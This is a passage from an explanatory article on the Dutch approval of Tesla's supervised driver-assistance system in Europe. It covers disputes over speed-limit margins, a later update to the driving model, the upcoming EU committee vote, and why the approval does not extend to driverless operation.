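ETSC argues that even a 10 per cent margin is illegal, because R171 forbids a setting that makes the system exceed the limit it has detected. A smaller margin also doesn't correct a wrong detection. If the car reads a 30 km/h zone as 50 km/h, a 10 per cent margin allows 55 km/h.

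This part of the dispute shows how a readable output can help a regulator. The car displays the limit it has detected, so a tester can compare it with the road sign and the car's speed. If the displayed limit is wrong, the fault is in detection. If the limit is right and the car still speeds with the margin set to zero, the fault is in how the system uses the limit.

### An update to the driving model

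On 16 November, RDW approved a second set of changes. The system now warns inattentive drivers earlier and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. ETSC objected that RDW should never have allowed hands-free driving at such speeds, because Tesla had never asked for an exemption for it.

ITHome's *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制* reports that the update also includes general improvements to the underlying driving model, and these matter more for verifying end-to-end systems. RDW tested the changes on its track and on public roads and found no negative effects. The article doesn't give the number of tests or how much of the network Tesla had retrained.

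Retraining can put old test results in doubt. RDW could still justify a short assessment if Tesla had shown that the new version drives almost exactly like the old one, or if RDW had repeated the most important original tests. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how much of the evidence from the first 18 months still applies.

### The EU vote

By late November, eleven other member states had recognised the Dutch approval: Belgium, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Italy still requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

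EU-wide approval depends on a committee of member states, the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. The draft agenda for its 15 December meeting lists the Dutch request "with possible vote", according to Mannes in *EU may vote on authorising Tesla assisted-driving system at Dec 15 meeting*. On 1 December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) still described a 15 December vote as only possible.

EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Twelve countries already allow the system, and Germany has promised its support, which would bring the total to 13. But countries that recognise the Dutch approval don't have to vote for EU-wide approval. France has said it won't authorise the system as it stands, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*. Still, ETSC knows of no Article 39 request that the committee has rejected.

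If the committee rejects the request, RDW must withdraw its approval within six months, and the national approvals based on it will end too. If the committee accepts it, the European Commission must adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the adapted rules. Other developers of end-to-end driver assistance might then no longer need individual exemptions.

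### Why the approval doesn't extend to driverless cars

According to Traficom, the system's "primary means of risk management" is monitoring and intervention by the driver. Just Auto reports that Estonian and Danish officials also cited the driver's role when asked about speeding. RDW therefore had to decide whether a Tesla is safe enough with an attentive driver, rather than with the network alone.

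Like Tesla's own collision figures, the record on Dutch roads leaves out the crashes that drivers prevented, so it can't be used to answer the second question. If drivers had prevented one crash every 10,000 kilometres, they would have prevented 2,400 in total, and RDW could still have reported no relevant incidents.

A driverless car would also need abilities that a supervised car can leave to its driver. If glare blinds the cameras, the supervised system can ask the driver to take over, but a driverless one has to reach a safe place by itself. Drivers are also responsible for noticing when a Tesla misreads a speed limit. Without a driver, the manufacturer's safety case would have to cover the whole driving task, including showing that the car reads speed limits correctly or stays safe when it doesn't.

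Tesla may not seek driverless approval for the network that RDW approved. According to The Next Web (2026), RDW first approved version 2026.3.6. The day before the approval, Elon Musk said that a future version, with ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, would far exceed human safety even without supervision. RDW's tests of the earlier network provide no direct evidence for that claim.
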